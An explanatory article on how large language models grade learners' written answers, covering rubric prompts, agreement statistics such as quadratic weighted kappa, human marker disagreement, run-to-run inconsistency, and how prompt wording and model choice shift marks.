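# Unfair and inconsistent grading of written answers by AI systems in education and workplace training

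## How does an AI system grade a written answer, and how is its grading judged?

Automated grading is the use of software to mark answers that learners write in their own words. These open-ended answers range from one sentence in a safety course to a long university essay, and they have no single correct wording. Researchers have written grading programs since the 1960s. Today's AI graders are mostly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text, including marks and comments, in reply to a prompt. Schools, universities and employers are interested in them because marking by hand takes skilled people a lot of time.

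Some marks are summative, meaning they count towards a result such as a degree class or a safety certificate. Formative marks and comments are meant to help the learner improve. The same software can produce both, but a mistake usually harms the learner more when the mark is summative.

### From answer to result

Suppose a course for maintenance staff sets this question: "A colleague has collapsed at the bottom of a storage tank. What should you do, and why?" The rubric, the written criteria for awarding marks, gives one mark for each of five points. Two are reasons: the air in the tank may be poisonous or short of oxygen, and anyone who climbs in may collapse too. The other three are actions: raising the alarm, leaving the rescue to a trained team with breathing equipment, and keeping other people away from the opening. A learner needs three marks to pass, and one learner writes: "Don't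 go in, there could be something wrong with the air and you'd pass out as well. Get help."

The answer includes the points about the air and about collapsing. One marker could reasonably accept "Get help" as raising the alarm and pass the learner, while another could reasonably want something more definite and fail them.

To grade a written answer with an LLM, a program puts the question, the rubric, a sample answer and the learner's answer into a prompt. *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) prints one such prompt, which the researchers used with OpenAI's o3-mini in a course on economics and computing. In it, they instruct the model to choose exactly one item from each rubric category and add up the points. They also state, in capital letters, that a student's solution need not match the sample solution. The model returns its output in a fixed format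 that other software can read. The researchers used a separate prompt to request feedback. They ran two copies of the model on each submission and had a third copy pick the better grade and feedback.

Most of the human judgement in such a system is in the rubric, so it matters who wrote it and how detailed it is. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) describes a prompt with the same rubric and correct solution that the human markers had, including notes on alternative valid solutions and penalties for common mistakes. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), where a set of questions came without a rubric, a model helped set the standard as well as apply it. The researchers had an LLM write a rubric with two or three sentences for each score level, based on the question, the available reference answers and up to ten student answers per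 level.

The tank question has a points-based rubric, so the marker looks for particular things and counts them. Essays more often have a levels-based rubric, which describes good work, adequate work and so on in general terms. The marker chooses the description that fits best, then an exact mark within that level. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that England's exams regulator Ofqual published in January 2026, points out that these tasks call for different kinds of judgement. An AI system's success at counting points is therefore weak evidence that it can grade essays well.

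To turn a mark into a result, a person or a rule compares it with a cut score, the mark that separates two outcomes such as pass and fail. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), the model proposes marks and comments and the instructor makes the final decision. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) adds an option to pass an answer to a human when the model's confidence is low. This works only if the confidence figure is informative, and it may not be. In March 2026, for *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Each model returned a percentage mark and a statement of its own confidence, but the researchers found the confidence figures uninformative and left them out of the analysis.

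*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* observes that simple LLM graders often mark each answer with no memory of earlier decisions. Human markers practise on sample answers, revise the rubric when something unexpected turns up, and compare borderline cases. A trainer who met "Get help" in the fifth script would decide how to mark it and apply that decision to the other forty. An LLM grader that starts afresh with each script can't do this unless somebody writes the decision into the prompt or builds a memory into the system.

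### Sixty years of grading programs

Ellis Page, an American researcher, argued in 1966 that computers could grade essays, and two years later published results from a program called Project Essay Grade. Programs of this kind measured countable features of the text, such as the number of words or subordinate clauses. They then fitted a formula that predicted the mark a human would give from those counts. Computing was too expensive for the idea to spread until the 1990s. By 1999 Educational Testing Service, the American testing organisation, was using its e-rater program commercially.

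In the 2010s, developers switched from choosing features by hand to having neural networks learn them. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) describes what became the standard method, which is to take a language model such as Google's BERT and train it further on essays that humans have already marked. These programs are usually more accurate than hand-built formulas but much harder to explain.

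All these methods need many human-marked essays, usually on the same question the program will grade. The best-known public collection comes from a 2012 competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), and holds between 723 and 1,805 essays for each of its eight questions. Few teachers have anything like that many. Exam boards in England could not easily get them either, since, as Williamson notes, they write new papers for each session and almost never try the questions out beforehand.

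Prompting a general-purpose LLM removes the need for a set of marked essays, so anyone with a rubric and a chatbot can start grading immediately. But developers could also hold back some of those marked essays and check the program's marks against them. A lecturer who pastes a rubric into a chatbot has no such check ready and doesn't have to create one. According to Corsi and colleagues, LLMs currently enter marking practice most often through staff prompting general models directly.

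The older methods still have some advantages. A formula that counts features always gives the same text the same mark, which a prompted LLM may not. Uto also cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which BERT-type models beat prompted LLMs when many marked essays were available. Those studies tested much weaker LLMs than the ones on sale at the end of 2026, so the gap may have closed.

### Reliability, validity and severity

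Reliability is how consistently the same answer gets the same mark when it is graded again. Validity is how well the mark reflects the knowledge or skill the question is meant to test. A program that awarded one mark for every ten words would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would measure only length.

Statisticians have a stricter definition of reliability, which becomes useful further on. Classical test theory treats each mark *X* as a true score *T* plus a random error *e*:

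$$X = T + e, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of } T}{\text{variance of } X}$$

If reliability is 0.8, 80% of the variation in marks comes from differences between the answers and 20% from error. On this definition, reliability is a property of a set of marks. In *Quantifying marker agreement*, a guide written for an exam board, Bramley (2007) recommends not using the word for an individual marker.

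Bramley lists four ways in which markers differ. They may disagree about what makes one answer better than another, or be more or less severe, marking low or high in general. They may also use the scale differently, for instance by crowding their marks into the middle, or be erratic. An AI grader can differ from a human in all of these ways, and no single number measures all four.

### Ten answers and six measures

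Here are invented marks for ten answers to the tank question. Answer F is the "Get help" answer. One AI grader is strict and takes a mark off every answer. The other is erratic and matches the human's mark on every answer except J, which it gets badly wrong.

| Answer | Human | Strict AI grader | Erratic AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 |
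| E | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| G | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| H | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| I | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| J | 5 | 4 | 2 |

These are the measures that researchers commonly report, with the figures for both graders.

| Measure | Meaning | Strict | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of answers with identical marks | 0% | 90% |
| Mean absolute error | Average gap in marks, ignoring its direction | 1.0 | 0.3 |
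| Signed bias | Average of AI mark minus human mark | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | How far both put the answers in the same order (1 = same order) | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | Share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between answers | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | Agreement beyond chance, with large gaps penalised more | 0.76 | 0.69 |

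The strict grader ranks the ten answers in the same order as the human, so its rank correlation is perfect. Yet with a cut score of three, the human passes seven people and the strict grader passes four. D, E and F fail because of who marked them, which a correlation cannot show. Bramley makes the same point about a marker who always gives one mark too many. The correlation stays high, but exact agreement falls sharply.

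The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes in several versions. The version in the table counts a grader's severity as disagreement, but another version leaves severity out and gives the strict grader 1.00. Readers therefore need to know which version a study used, and a study that reports only "the ICC" doesn't tell them.

QWK is the usual headline figure in research on essay grading. The formula is

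$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{actual}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Each gap between the human's mark and the AI's mark gets a weight, which is the square of the gap divided by the square of the largest gap the scale allows. On a scale from 0 to 5 the largest gap is five marks, so the divisor is 25. A three-mark gap counts nine times as much as a one-mark gap. *D*<sub>actual</sub> is the average weight over all the answers, and *D*<sub>chance</sub> is the average to expect if somebody shuffled the AI's marks at random among the answers.

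The strict grader's mark differs from the human's by one on every answer. Each gap has weight 1/25, so the top of the fraction is 0.04. The bottom comes from pairing each of the ten human marks with each of the ten AI marks. The squared gaps over those 100 pairs add up to 412, an average of 4.12, and dividing by 25 gives 0.1648. So κ = 1 − 0.04/0.1648 = 0.76.

The erratic grader has one gap of three marks. Its square is 9, which averages 0.9 over ten answers, or 0.036 when divided by 25. The squared gaps for the 100 pairs now add up to 294, so the denominator is 0.1176 and κ = 1 − 0.036/0.1176 = 0.69.

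An automated grader that works alongside human markers customarily needs a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of at least 0.70, according to Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. The strict grader meets this threshold even though it matches the human on none of the answers and fails three people who should have passed. The erratic grader falls below it, despite matching the human on nine answers out of ten and wrongly failing only one person.

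This is partly an effect of using ten answers, and the erratic grader's mistake is a bad one: it fails somebody who earned full marks. Still, the arithmetic behind the strict grader's score is general. Uto uses a close approximation that splits QWK into two parts:

$$\kappa \approx r \times \frac{2\sigma_A\sigma_H}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_H^2 + (\mu_A - \mu_H)^2}$$

The correlation *r* measures how well the AI and the human agree on the order of the answers. The fraction shrinks when the AI's average (μ<sub>A</sub>) or spread (σ<sub>A</sub>) differs from the human's. For the strict grader, *r* is 1 and the fraction is 3.12/4.12, which gives a QWK of 0.76 again. If the class had been more mixed, with human marks on a longer scale and twice as spread out, the same one-mark severity would have given a QWK of 0.93. The grader would be no better, but its severity would be smaller relative to the differences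 between learners.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) depends on the range and distribution of marks as well as on how closely markers agree. Doewes and colleagues show that swapping the marks 1 and 2 in the set 1, 2, 3 gives a QWK of 0.50, while the same swap in the set 1, 2, 4 gives 0.78. In 2023 they also trained essay-scoring models on ASAP data. On one question, QWK was 0.675 when the target was the average of two human marks and 0.702 when it was their sum. The essays and human marks were the same, but the difference was enough to change the verdict from reject to accept. QWK can also be low when markers nearly always agree, if most answers get the same mark. In another of their examples, two markers agree on more than 99% of 1,000 answers, nearly all of which got a 9, and QWK is 0.488. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay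 Scoring Models*, report unstable or misleading values when samples are small, marks are unbalanced or score ranges differ.

Bramley has a simpler objection to the kappa family, which is that an exam board cares less about whether its markers beat chance than about "how far they fall short of perfection". Bramley would rather see the distribution of differences between the marker's marks and the senior examiner's. For a grader with a cut score, one could also count the people whose result changes. *Using simulated data to model the effect of inter-marker correlation*, a Cambridge study, starts from the same concern, that candidates have more reason to worry about a different grade than about a different mark.

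In the study by Corsi and colleagues, agreement was highest at Cambridge, where GPT-5.4 gave the same mark as the human marker on 32% of assignments. Its marks differed from the human marks by 5.0 percentage points on average and were 2.6 points lower overall. Its rank correlation with the human marks was 0.67, and its QWK was 0.61. Whether these results are good depends on how well a second human marker would have done.

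### How far human markers agree

Human markers often don't agree very well with each other. Corsi and colleagues collect the published figures for work like theirs. In UK psychology degrees, a 1997 study by Dracup found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units, and lower ones for optional units. A 1990 study by Laming found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 between pairs of examiners who marked university exam answers without seeing each other's marks.

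The range from 0.47 to 0.93 is wide. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of marks have in common, which is about 22% at 0.47 and 86% at 0.93. A claim that an AI grader performs "at human level" could refer to either end. GPT-5.4's 0.67 at Cambridge falls inside the range, but that is a fairly modest result when the range is this wide. Correlations also don't measure severity, so two lecturers' marks could correlate at 0.93 even if one lecturer marked more harshly and failed students whom the other passed.

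*Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) describes an experiment in which Newstead and Dennis asked 14 experienced psychology examiners to mark the same six scripts. One examiner gave an essay 85, an excellent first, and another gave the same essay 50, on the border between a second and a third. In an Australian biology exam that Lucas studied in 1971, six examiners marked 44 scripts on a scale from 0 to 6. All six agreed on only one script. Twelve scripts got a 0 from one examiner and a 3 from another, although the examiners were supposed to reserve 0 for answers that were missing or completely irrelevant.

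Such results are old, but a 2016 study found that markers still disagreed. In it, 24 academics from 20 UK universities each marked five pieces of work that had originally been on the border between an upper and a lower second. According to Times Higher Education's *Examiners give hugely different marks*, some essays received a first from one marker and a third from another, and only seven of the 24 academics placed all five pieces within two adjacent grade bands. The study itself, *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* by Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues, found that assessors differed in which criteria they used, how they ranked them and how they scored work against them.

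People do not always mark from the rubric. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked twelve lecturers to think aloud while grading. The lecturers judged the work as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them to check or justify a mark they had already reached. An LLM given only the written criteria, even improved ones, may therefore be missing part of what the human marks are based on.

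Human graders disagree more in some subjects than in others. Brooks cites a 1996 comparison of school exams in England that found extremely high reliability in mathematics and notably lower reliability in English. Questions with checkable answers leave less room for opinion, so an AI grader should be compared with human graders on the same kind of task.

### The human mark as a noisy reference

A multiple-choice answer has a correct mark, but the tank answer has two defensible marks and an essay may have a range of them. Exam boards deal with this by treating a senior examiner's mark as "definitive". Williamson stresses that a definitive mark does not have the same status as a correct one, so comparing other marks with it measures agreement, not accuracy.

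In 1949 Wiseman had teams of four mark children's compositions independently and added up their marks. Wiseman thought disagreement between the markers was not just error, because each noticed different things and together they gave a rounder picture of the work. Cox objected in 1967 that adding marks was merely a device for getting the same total every time. Pilliner's reply two years later, which Brooks also recounts, seems right: the total means something if the markers agree to a fair extent about which work is better, and very little if each consistently follows a private standard.

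The reply also shows that the "true score" in classical test theory is the average mark that a whole population of markers would give. If nearly all markers overrate long essays, their true scores will be too high, and an AI grader that reproduces those scores perfectly will overrate long essays too.

Even with that limitation, the theory lets researchers calculate how well a perfect grader would appear to do. Uto supposes that a program predicts every true score exactly, and that researchers test it against the average of two human marks. That average still contains error, so the program cannot agree with it completely. The program's highest possible correlation with that average is the square root of the reliability of the averaged marks, and its highest possible QWK is about the same.

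ELLIPSE is a collection of essays by learners of English, each marked by two people from a pool of 26. The average QWK between the two markers is 0.50, which implies that about half of the variation in one person's marks is error. Averaging the two marks cancels some of that error and raises the reliability to about two thirds. A flawless grader would therefore score 0.82, the square root of two thirds, against the averaged marks. On the ASAP essays, where the human markers agree more (0.75), it would score 0.93.

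A program can appear to agree with humans more than they agree with each other because its marks are compared with an averaged human mark, which is less noisy than the single mark each human is compared with. On ELLIPSE, a BERT model that Uto trained reached an average QWK of 0.54, above the 0.50 between human markers. But Uto calculated that a grader with as much error as one human marker would score 0.58 against the averaged mark, so the BERT model falls slightly short of a human on the fairer comparison. MTAA, a stronger purpose-built system, reached 0.69, although on a different split of the data.

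The calculation assumes that markers' errors are independent. If the two humans share a bias, averaging does not remove it, and Uto warns that the real ceiling may then be lower. AI graders can also share errors, so agreement between several models does not prove that their marks are right. According to Williamson, disagreement between two humans reflects their individual quirks, but disagreement between an AI grader and a human may also include a systematic difference, such as greater sensitivity to spelling, that pushes certain learners' marks in the same direction every time. A single agreement figure combines the two, so agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity, according to both Williamson and the testing guidelines that the working paper reviews.

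## Does the same answer get the same mark twice?

An AI grader can give the same answer different marks on different runs, even when the model, prompt and rubric stay the same. This variation tends to be small for short answers worth a mark or two, and larger for essays and projects. Learners normally see only the mark from one run, so they can't tell whether it is higher or lower than the grader would usually give.

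### Why the mark can change

A large language model (LLM) writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a number. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. When marking the borderline "Get help" answer to the tank question, where three marks are a pass, the model might assign a probability of 60% to the token "3" and 40% to the token "2". If the software picks at random in those proportions, the learner fails in two runs out of five on average.

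A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If a token has probability *p*<sub>i</sub> at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the learner fails in 31% of runs instead of 40%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the likelier token every time, so the learner always passes. The decision is still just as close, but repeating the run no longer shows this.

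Many graders also write a comment or reasoning before the mark. One different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different mark, so two runs have more chances to diverge when the output is long.

Some graders can't run at temperature zero. Chat apps usually don't offer the setting, so a lecturer who pastes a rubric into a chatbot has to use the default. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) used GPT-5 models that don't allow a temperature below 1.

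Even temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical output from a commercial service, as Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) name two causes in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. The first is batching, in which a provider processes many customers' requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order gives a slightly different total, which is enough to change the mark when "3" and "2" are almost equally likely. The second is mixture of experts, a design in which the model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which ones it uses. Companies that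 host the same model may also use different hardware or settings.

### Short answers

In a study that first appeared in March 2026, Yeadon and colleagues had the AI model DeepSeek-V3.2 grade 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions five times at temperature zero. DeepSeek gave 89% of the answers the same mark on all five runs when it had no model solution, and 93% when it had one. Most questions were worth only one or two marks, and most of the changes were of a single mark. Changes of more than two marks were rare and occurred mainly on multi-step questions, where the grader has to decide how much partial credit to give. GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers, so the figures might be different for real students' work.

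At Sorbonne University in Paris, Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026) had each model grade 902 real students' medical exam answers twice, at its default temperature, between July and September 2025. They report the results in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*. Each answer could get 0, 0.5 or 1. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between a model's two sets of marks was 0.93 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.85 for GPT-5 and only 0.36 for Mistral Pro. Between 4% and 8% of Claude's marks changed, compared with 8% to 16% of GPT-5's and 28% to 56% of Mistral's.

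The three human examiners also marked everything twice, at least three months apart, and their agreement with their own earlier marks was 0.85, 0.90 and 0.98. So the better models were about as consistent as experienced examiners. However, the researchers put many answers to a question into the same prompt, so an answer's mark may have depended partly on the other answers.

At the Charité hospital in Berlin, Stadler and colleagues tested four models on 122 summaries that medical students had written about simulated patients. Each model scored every summary five times at temperature zero with each of four prompts, using six criteria worth at most one or two points each. The researchers measured exact agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when all runs match. Claude Sonnet 4's kappa was 0.99 or 1.00 with every prompt. GPT-4o's was 0.59 when the prompt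 contained only the basic instructions, and at least 0.92 when it also included worked examples, a request to think step by step, or both. Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a local computer, never got above 0.52.

The same study reports intraclass correlations of at least 0.88 for every model, including Mistral 7B, but these are for the average of five runs, and a learner would usually get only one. A reliability of 0.88 for a five-run average corresponds to about 0.59 for a single run. The runs also followed one another within an hour or two, so the results don't show whether a summary would get the same score a month later, when the provider might have changed the model version.

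Claude was almost perfectly consistent but was not the most accurate grader. With the basic prompt, it gave identical scores on all five runs, but only 59% of those scores matched the human experts' scores. Mistral Large was much less consistent with that prompt, with a consistency score of 0.66, but it matched the experts 76% of the time.

*On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026), a paper in *Educational and Psychological Measurement*, reports a similar result. According to *LLM 자동 채점의 일관성*, an online summary in Korean, models from five families (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Qwen) were each almost perfectly consistent when repeatedly scoring the same answers, at every temperature tested, but their consistency did not indicate how accurate they were.

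### Notebooks, essays and projects

Results for longer work are much less reassuring. In a study published in November 2026, Hajizada and colleagues used LLMs to grade homework in a machine learning course. The homework consisted of notebooks that mixed code, charts and written analysis. Four OpenAI models each graded 23 students' notebooks five times.

| Model | Students with the same total on all five runs | Largest gap between one student's totals |
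|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 65.2% | 1.0 point |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 47.8% | 3.0 points |
| gpt-5 | 13.0% | 5.0 points |
| gpt-5-mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points |

With gpt-5, only three of the 23 students got the same total every time. The researchers attribute this mainly to temperature, since gpt-4.1 ran at zero and gpt-5 couldn't. They may be right, but they didn't test this by running gpt-4.1 at temperature 1. When Yeadon and colleagues raised DeepSeek's temperature to 0.4 and 0.8 on short physics questions, between 91% and 97% of answers still got identical marks, which is no worse than at zero. Another possible explanation is that the GPT-5 models reason at length before they answer, which gives the runs more chances to differ.

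Yeadon and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2 grade 60 scripts six times at temperature zero. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words on the history and philosophy of physics, some by students and some by AI, and each essay was worth 20 marks. None of the 60 scripts got the same total on all six runs, and only about 10% of the individual essay marks were identical. The standard deviation of a script's total was typically about 3 marks out of 100, and some totals moved by as much as 15.

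Part of this could have come from the hosting, because one company served the first three runs and another served the rest. The two hosts' average marks differed by about 2, putting each about one mark from the overall average. By a rough calculation, this difference explains about a tenth of the variance. The researchers conclude that the instability comes from the model. Still, a two-mark difference would matter if half a class's answers were graded through one host and half through the other.

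DeepSeek's ranking of the scripts varied much less between runs than its marks did. The rank correlation between runs was 0.82 without marking guidance and 0.85 with it. Its average correlation with the human ranking was 0.15 without guidance and −0.03 with it, but the human ranking was too unreliable to judge it by. Five people marked the scripts, and the average rank correlation between any two of them was 0.05. By the calculation in the previous section, even a flawless grader would reach a correlation of only about 0.4 with the average of their marks. These data therefore can't settle whether DeepSeek ranked the scripts well.

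*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, November 2026) tested the most recent models. Seven models, at their default settings, graded data science projects against a 26-item rubric. AI models had written the projects, so the results are not direct evidence about how AI grades learners' work, although the assignment came from a real undergraduate course. The same grader marked each final project three times. The three marks differed by almost 4 percentage points on average and were identical for 12% of projects.

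GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average differences of about 2 points, and GLM-5.3 Flash was the least consistent, with an average difference of 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical marks most often, for 33% of projects, but mainly because it gave so many projects 100%.

Alexander's graders also marked each project again after the AI writer had revised it. About half of the changes in score between the second and third versions were smaller than the grader's run-to-run difference. So if a student revises an essay and gains two points from an AI grader, the essay may have improved, or the score may only have varied between runs.

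### Why the findings differ

| Study | Work graded | Gradings and temperature | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues, questions | Short physics answers, mostly 1–2 marks | 5, at zero | 89–93% of marks identical |
| Stadler and colleagues | Clinical summaries, 1–2 points per criterion | 5, at zero | Fleiss' kappa 0.32–1.00 |
| Sidali and colleagues | Medical short answers, 0, 0.5 or 1 | 2, default | QWK 0.36–0.93 |
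| Hajizada and colleagues | Notebooks with 26 questions | 5, at zero where possible | 13–65% of totals identical |
| Yeadon and colleagues, essays | Scripts of five essays, 100 marks | 6, at zero | No totals identical |
| Alexander | AI-written projects, percentage marks | 3, default | 12% of marks identical |

Some of the spread comes from whether researchers compare totals or marks on single questions. A change in the mark on any question changes the total, unless another change cancels it out. The notebooks had 26 questions. If each question independently had a 98.4% chance of getting the same mark on all five runs, about 65% of totals would be identical, as with gpt-4.1. If the chance were 92.5%, only 13% would be, as with gpt-5. So gpt-5's marks on single questions may have been about as stable as DeepSeek's on the physics questions.

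Agreement also depends on the number of runs. Suppose a model gives an answer one mark 90% of the time and a different mark the other 10%. Two runs will agree 82% of the time, but five runs will all agree only 59% of the time. Finer scales lower agreement too, because a slight change in the grader's judgement will change a mark out of 100 but usually not a mark on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1.

Consistency also depends on the task. A physics answer is often either right or wrong, so one mark is much more probable than any other. An essay could reasonably get 12, 13 or 14 out of 20, and the model's probabilities are likely to be spread across all three. Models also differ on identical work, as the results from Paris and Berlin show. Jiao, Song and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, found better self-consistency in some of the older models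 they tested, including ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they warn against ranking models on their small sample. A school therefore can't look up how consistent its AI grader will be and has to test it by having it grade some of the school's own answers several times.

### When a few marks decide the result

A standard deviation of 2 or 3 marks out of 100 can decide the result for a learner near a cut score, though it is harmless for a learner well clear of it.

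Suppose the pass mark is 50 and a learner's work deserves 51. The AI grader is right on average, so over many runs its marks would average 51, with a standard deviation of 2. That is roughly the variation Alexander found in the steadiest models. If the marks follow a normal distribution and nobody rounds them, the chance that a single run fails the learner is

$$P(X < 50) = \Phi\left(\frac{50 - 51}{2}\right) = \Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.31$$

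where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. So about 31% of single runs fail a learner who should pass. With a standard deviation of 3, as for the physics essays, it would be 37%.

This is unfair because two learners could hand in equally good work and one could pass while the other failed. If the course reran the grader on request, a learner in this position who failed and asked for a rerun would have a 69% chance of passing it, while one who didn't ask would keep the failing mark.

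### What averaging can fix

The obvious remedy is to grade each answer several times and average the marks. If the runs are independent, averaging *k* of them divides the standard deviation by the square root of *k*. With four runs, the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, and the learner's chance of failing falls to Φ(−1), or about 16%. With 16 runs, the chance of failing is about 2%.

The runs have to be independent. Four marks from the same chatbot conversation are not, because the model's input for each new mark includes the earlier ones. Four separate runs cost four times as much as one, but that may still be cheap. Hajizada and colleagues paid about 11 cents per student for each run of gpt-4.1.

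Averaging only removes errors that change from run to run. Adding a constant error *b* to the earlier equation for a mark gives

$$X = T + b + e$$

where *T* is now the mark the work deserves. If the random error *e* has standard deviation σ, the average squared error of a mark averaged over *k* runs is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Averaging marks from more runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct a grader's bias. If a learner's work deserves 51 and the grader is two marks too harsh on average, its marks will still average 49.

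| Runs averaged | Chance of failing if the grader is right on average | Chance of failing if the grader is two marks too harsh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 16% | 84% |
| 16 | 2% | 98% |

With the harsh grader, averaging makes the wrong result more certain, whereas a single run gave the learner a 31% chance of passing. If the grader is instead two marks too generous, averaging makes a trainee whose answer deserves 49 almost sure to pass.

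Constant errors can be far larger than two marks. GPT-6 Sol was one of the steadiest graders in Alexander's study, yet when it marked 56 real student projects, its marks averaged 48 points out of 100 below the teaching assistants'. The teaching assistants may have been generous, and GPT-6 Sol had no record of whether the students' code ran, but repeat runs would not close a gap of that size.

In *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026) describe a system that graded each handwritten answer in an electronics quiz three times, then used another call to the model to merge the results. They ran the whole system three times and compared its marks with the lecturer's. Even with the merging, GPT-5.2 marked too generously by 6.5, 6.4 and 6.1 points in the three runs when it was not given the lecturer's model solution. With the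 solution, the average error was less than one point in every run.

Merging didn't remove all the random variation either. Gemini 3 Pro also had the solution, and its marks averaged 3.0 points too high in one run and 2.7 too low in the next. This was one quiz in a class of about 15, so one or two badly marked scripts could account for much of that difference.

The Sorbonne figures can be used to check roughly whether a model's error is mostly random or mostly repeated from run to run. If two runs are related only through the human marks, the correlation between them should be about the product of their correlations with those marks. QWK isn't quite a correlation, but it is close enough for a rough check. Mistral Pro's two runs scored 0.63 and 0.56 against the human marks. The product is 0.35, and the runs agreed with each other at 0.36, so nearly all of Mistral's error looks random and averaging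 runs should help a lot. For GPT-5 the product is 0.61, but its runs agreed at 0.85, so it mostly departed from the human marks in the same way both times, and averaging more runs would help little.

Combining different models may go further, because their constant errors can partly cancel out, but only to the extent that those errors differ. According to the Korean summary, the *Educational and Psychological Measurement* paper found that a majority vote across models was more accurate than a single model. Yeadon and colleagues averaged the marks of five models on the physics essays. When the prompt included sample essays with their human marks, the combined mark was only 3.2 points away from the average human mark. Yet its rank correlation with the human marks was 0.03, so the samples brought the marks roughly to the human level without improving agreement on which essays were better.

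## How much does the mark depend on the prompt, the model and its version?

Whoever sets up an AI grader writes its prompt, picks a model and decides whether to mark learners separately or together. The provider may later replace the model with a new version. Learners rarely see any of this, but each choice can raise or lower the marks of a whole class. Averaging repeat runs doesn't correct this, because every run uses the same prompt and model.

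### Telling the grader to be strict

A lecturer who finds an AI grader too generous might add a line to the prompt telling it to be strict. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested this in September 2026 on a computer vision exam worth 35 marks. Two people had independently graded each of the 570 students, and the researchers compared the AI marks with the average of the two human marks. They tried 171 combinations of model, prompt and settings, mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

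With a neutral prompt, the 17 open-weight models were off by between 2.9 and 7.5 marks on average. The two human graders differed from each other by 2.6. The researchers then told the models to act as a harsh teaching assistant, award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and never give partial credit if the code didn't run. With these instructions, 14 of the 17 fell out of the researchers' "graded band".

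To stay in the band, a model's average error must be below 8 marks out of 35, about three times the gap between the human graders, and it must not give nearly everyone zero. This standard is lenient, since a grader that is wrong by seven marks on average still passes. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B stopped grading, with average totals of 0.00 out of 35. Larger size did not reliably keep a model in the band. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, was off by 21 marks on average.

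The word "harsh" accounted for little of the error. When the researchers kept the two rules about withholding credit but replaced "harsh" with "strict", "rigorous" or "fair", average errors changed by only about one or two marks. The ban on partial credit, which contradicts the rubric's practice of awarding marks for separate parts of a task, alone made two of three models give nearly everyone zero. Both humans gave one student's answer to a 12-mark question full marks, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B listed parts worth 10 marks in its comments and then entered zero.

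Conflicting instructions may explain part of that case, but they can't explain all of it. Removing the breakdown of marks from the prompt should have reduced the conflict, yet it increased the error in all five models the researchers tested.

The strict wording affected the leading commercial models much less. Their average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 marks for GPT-5.5, from 3.5 to 5.2 for Claude Opus 5 and from 1.9 to 2.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three stayed in the band, but GPT-5.5's error went from slightly below the gap between human graders to well above it.

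Habibullah and colleagues repeated the test on a machine learning exam with 1,038 students and about 65 marks. The strict prompt made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse and pushed four out of the band, but it made the other seven better. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the models had been too generous on this exam. Qwen3-Coder-480B had given 9.5 marks too many on average, and the strict prompt cancelled part of that excess. On the computer vision exam, no model had been more than 1.7 marks too generous, so there was little to cancel and none improved. A lecturer who found that "be strict" helped on one exam would therefore have no reason to expect it to help on the next.

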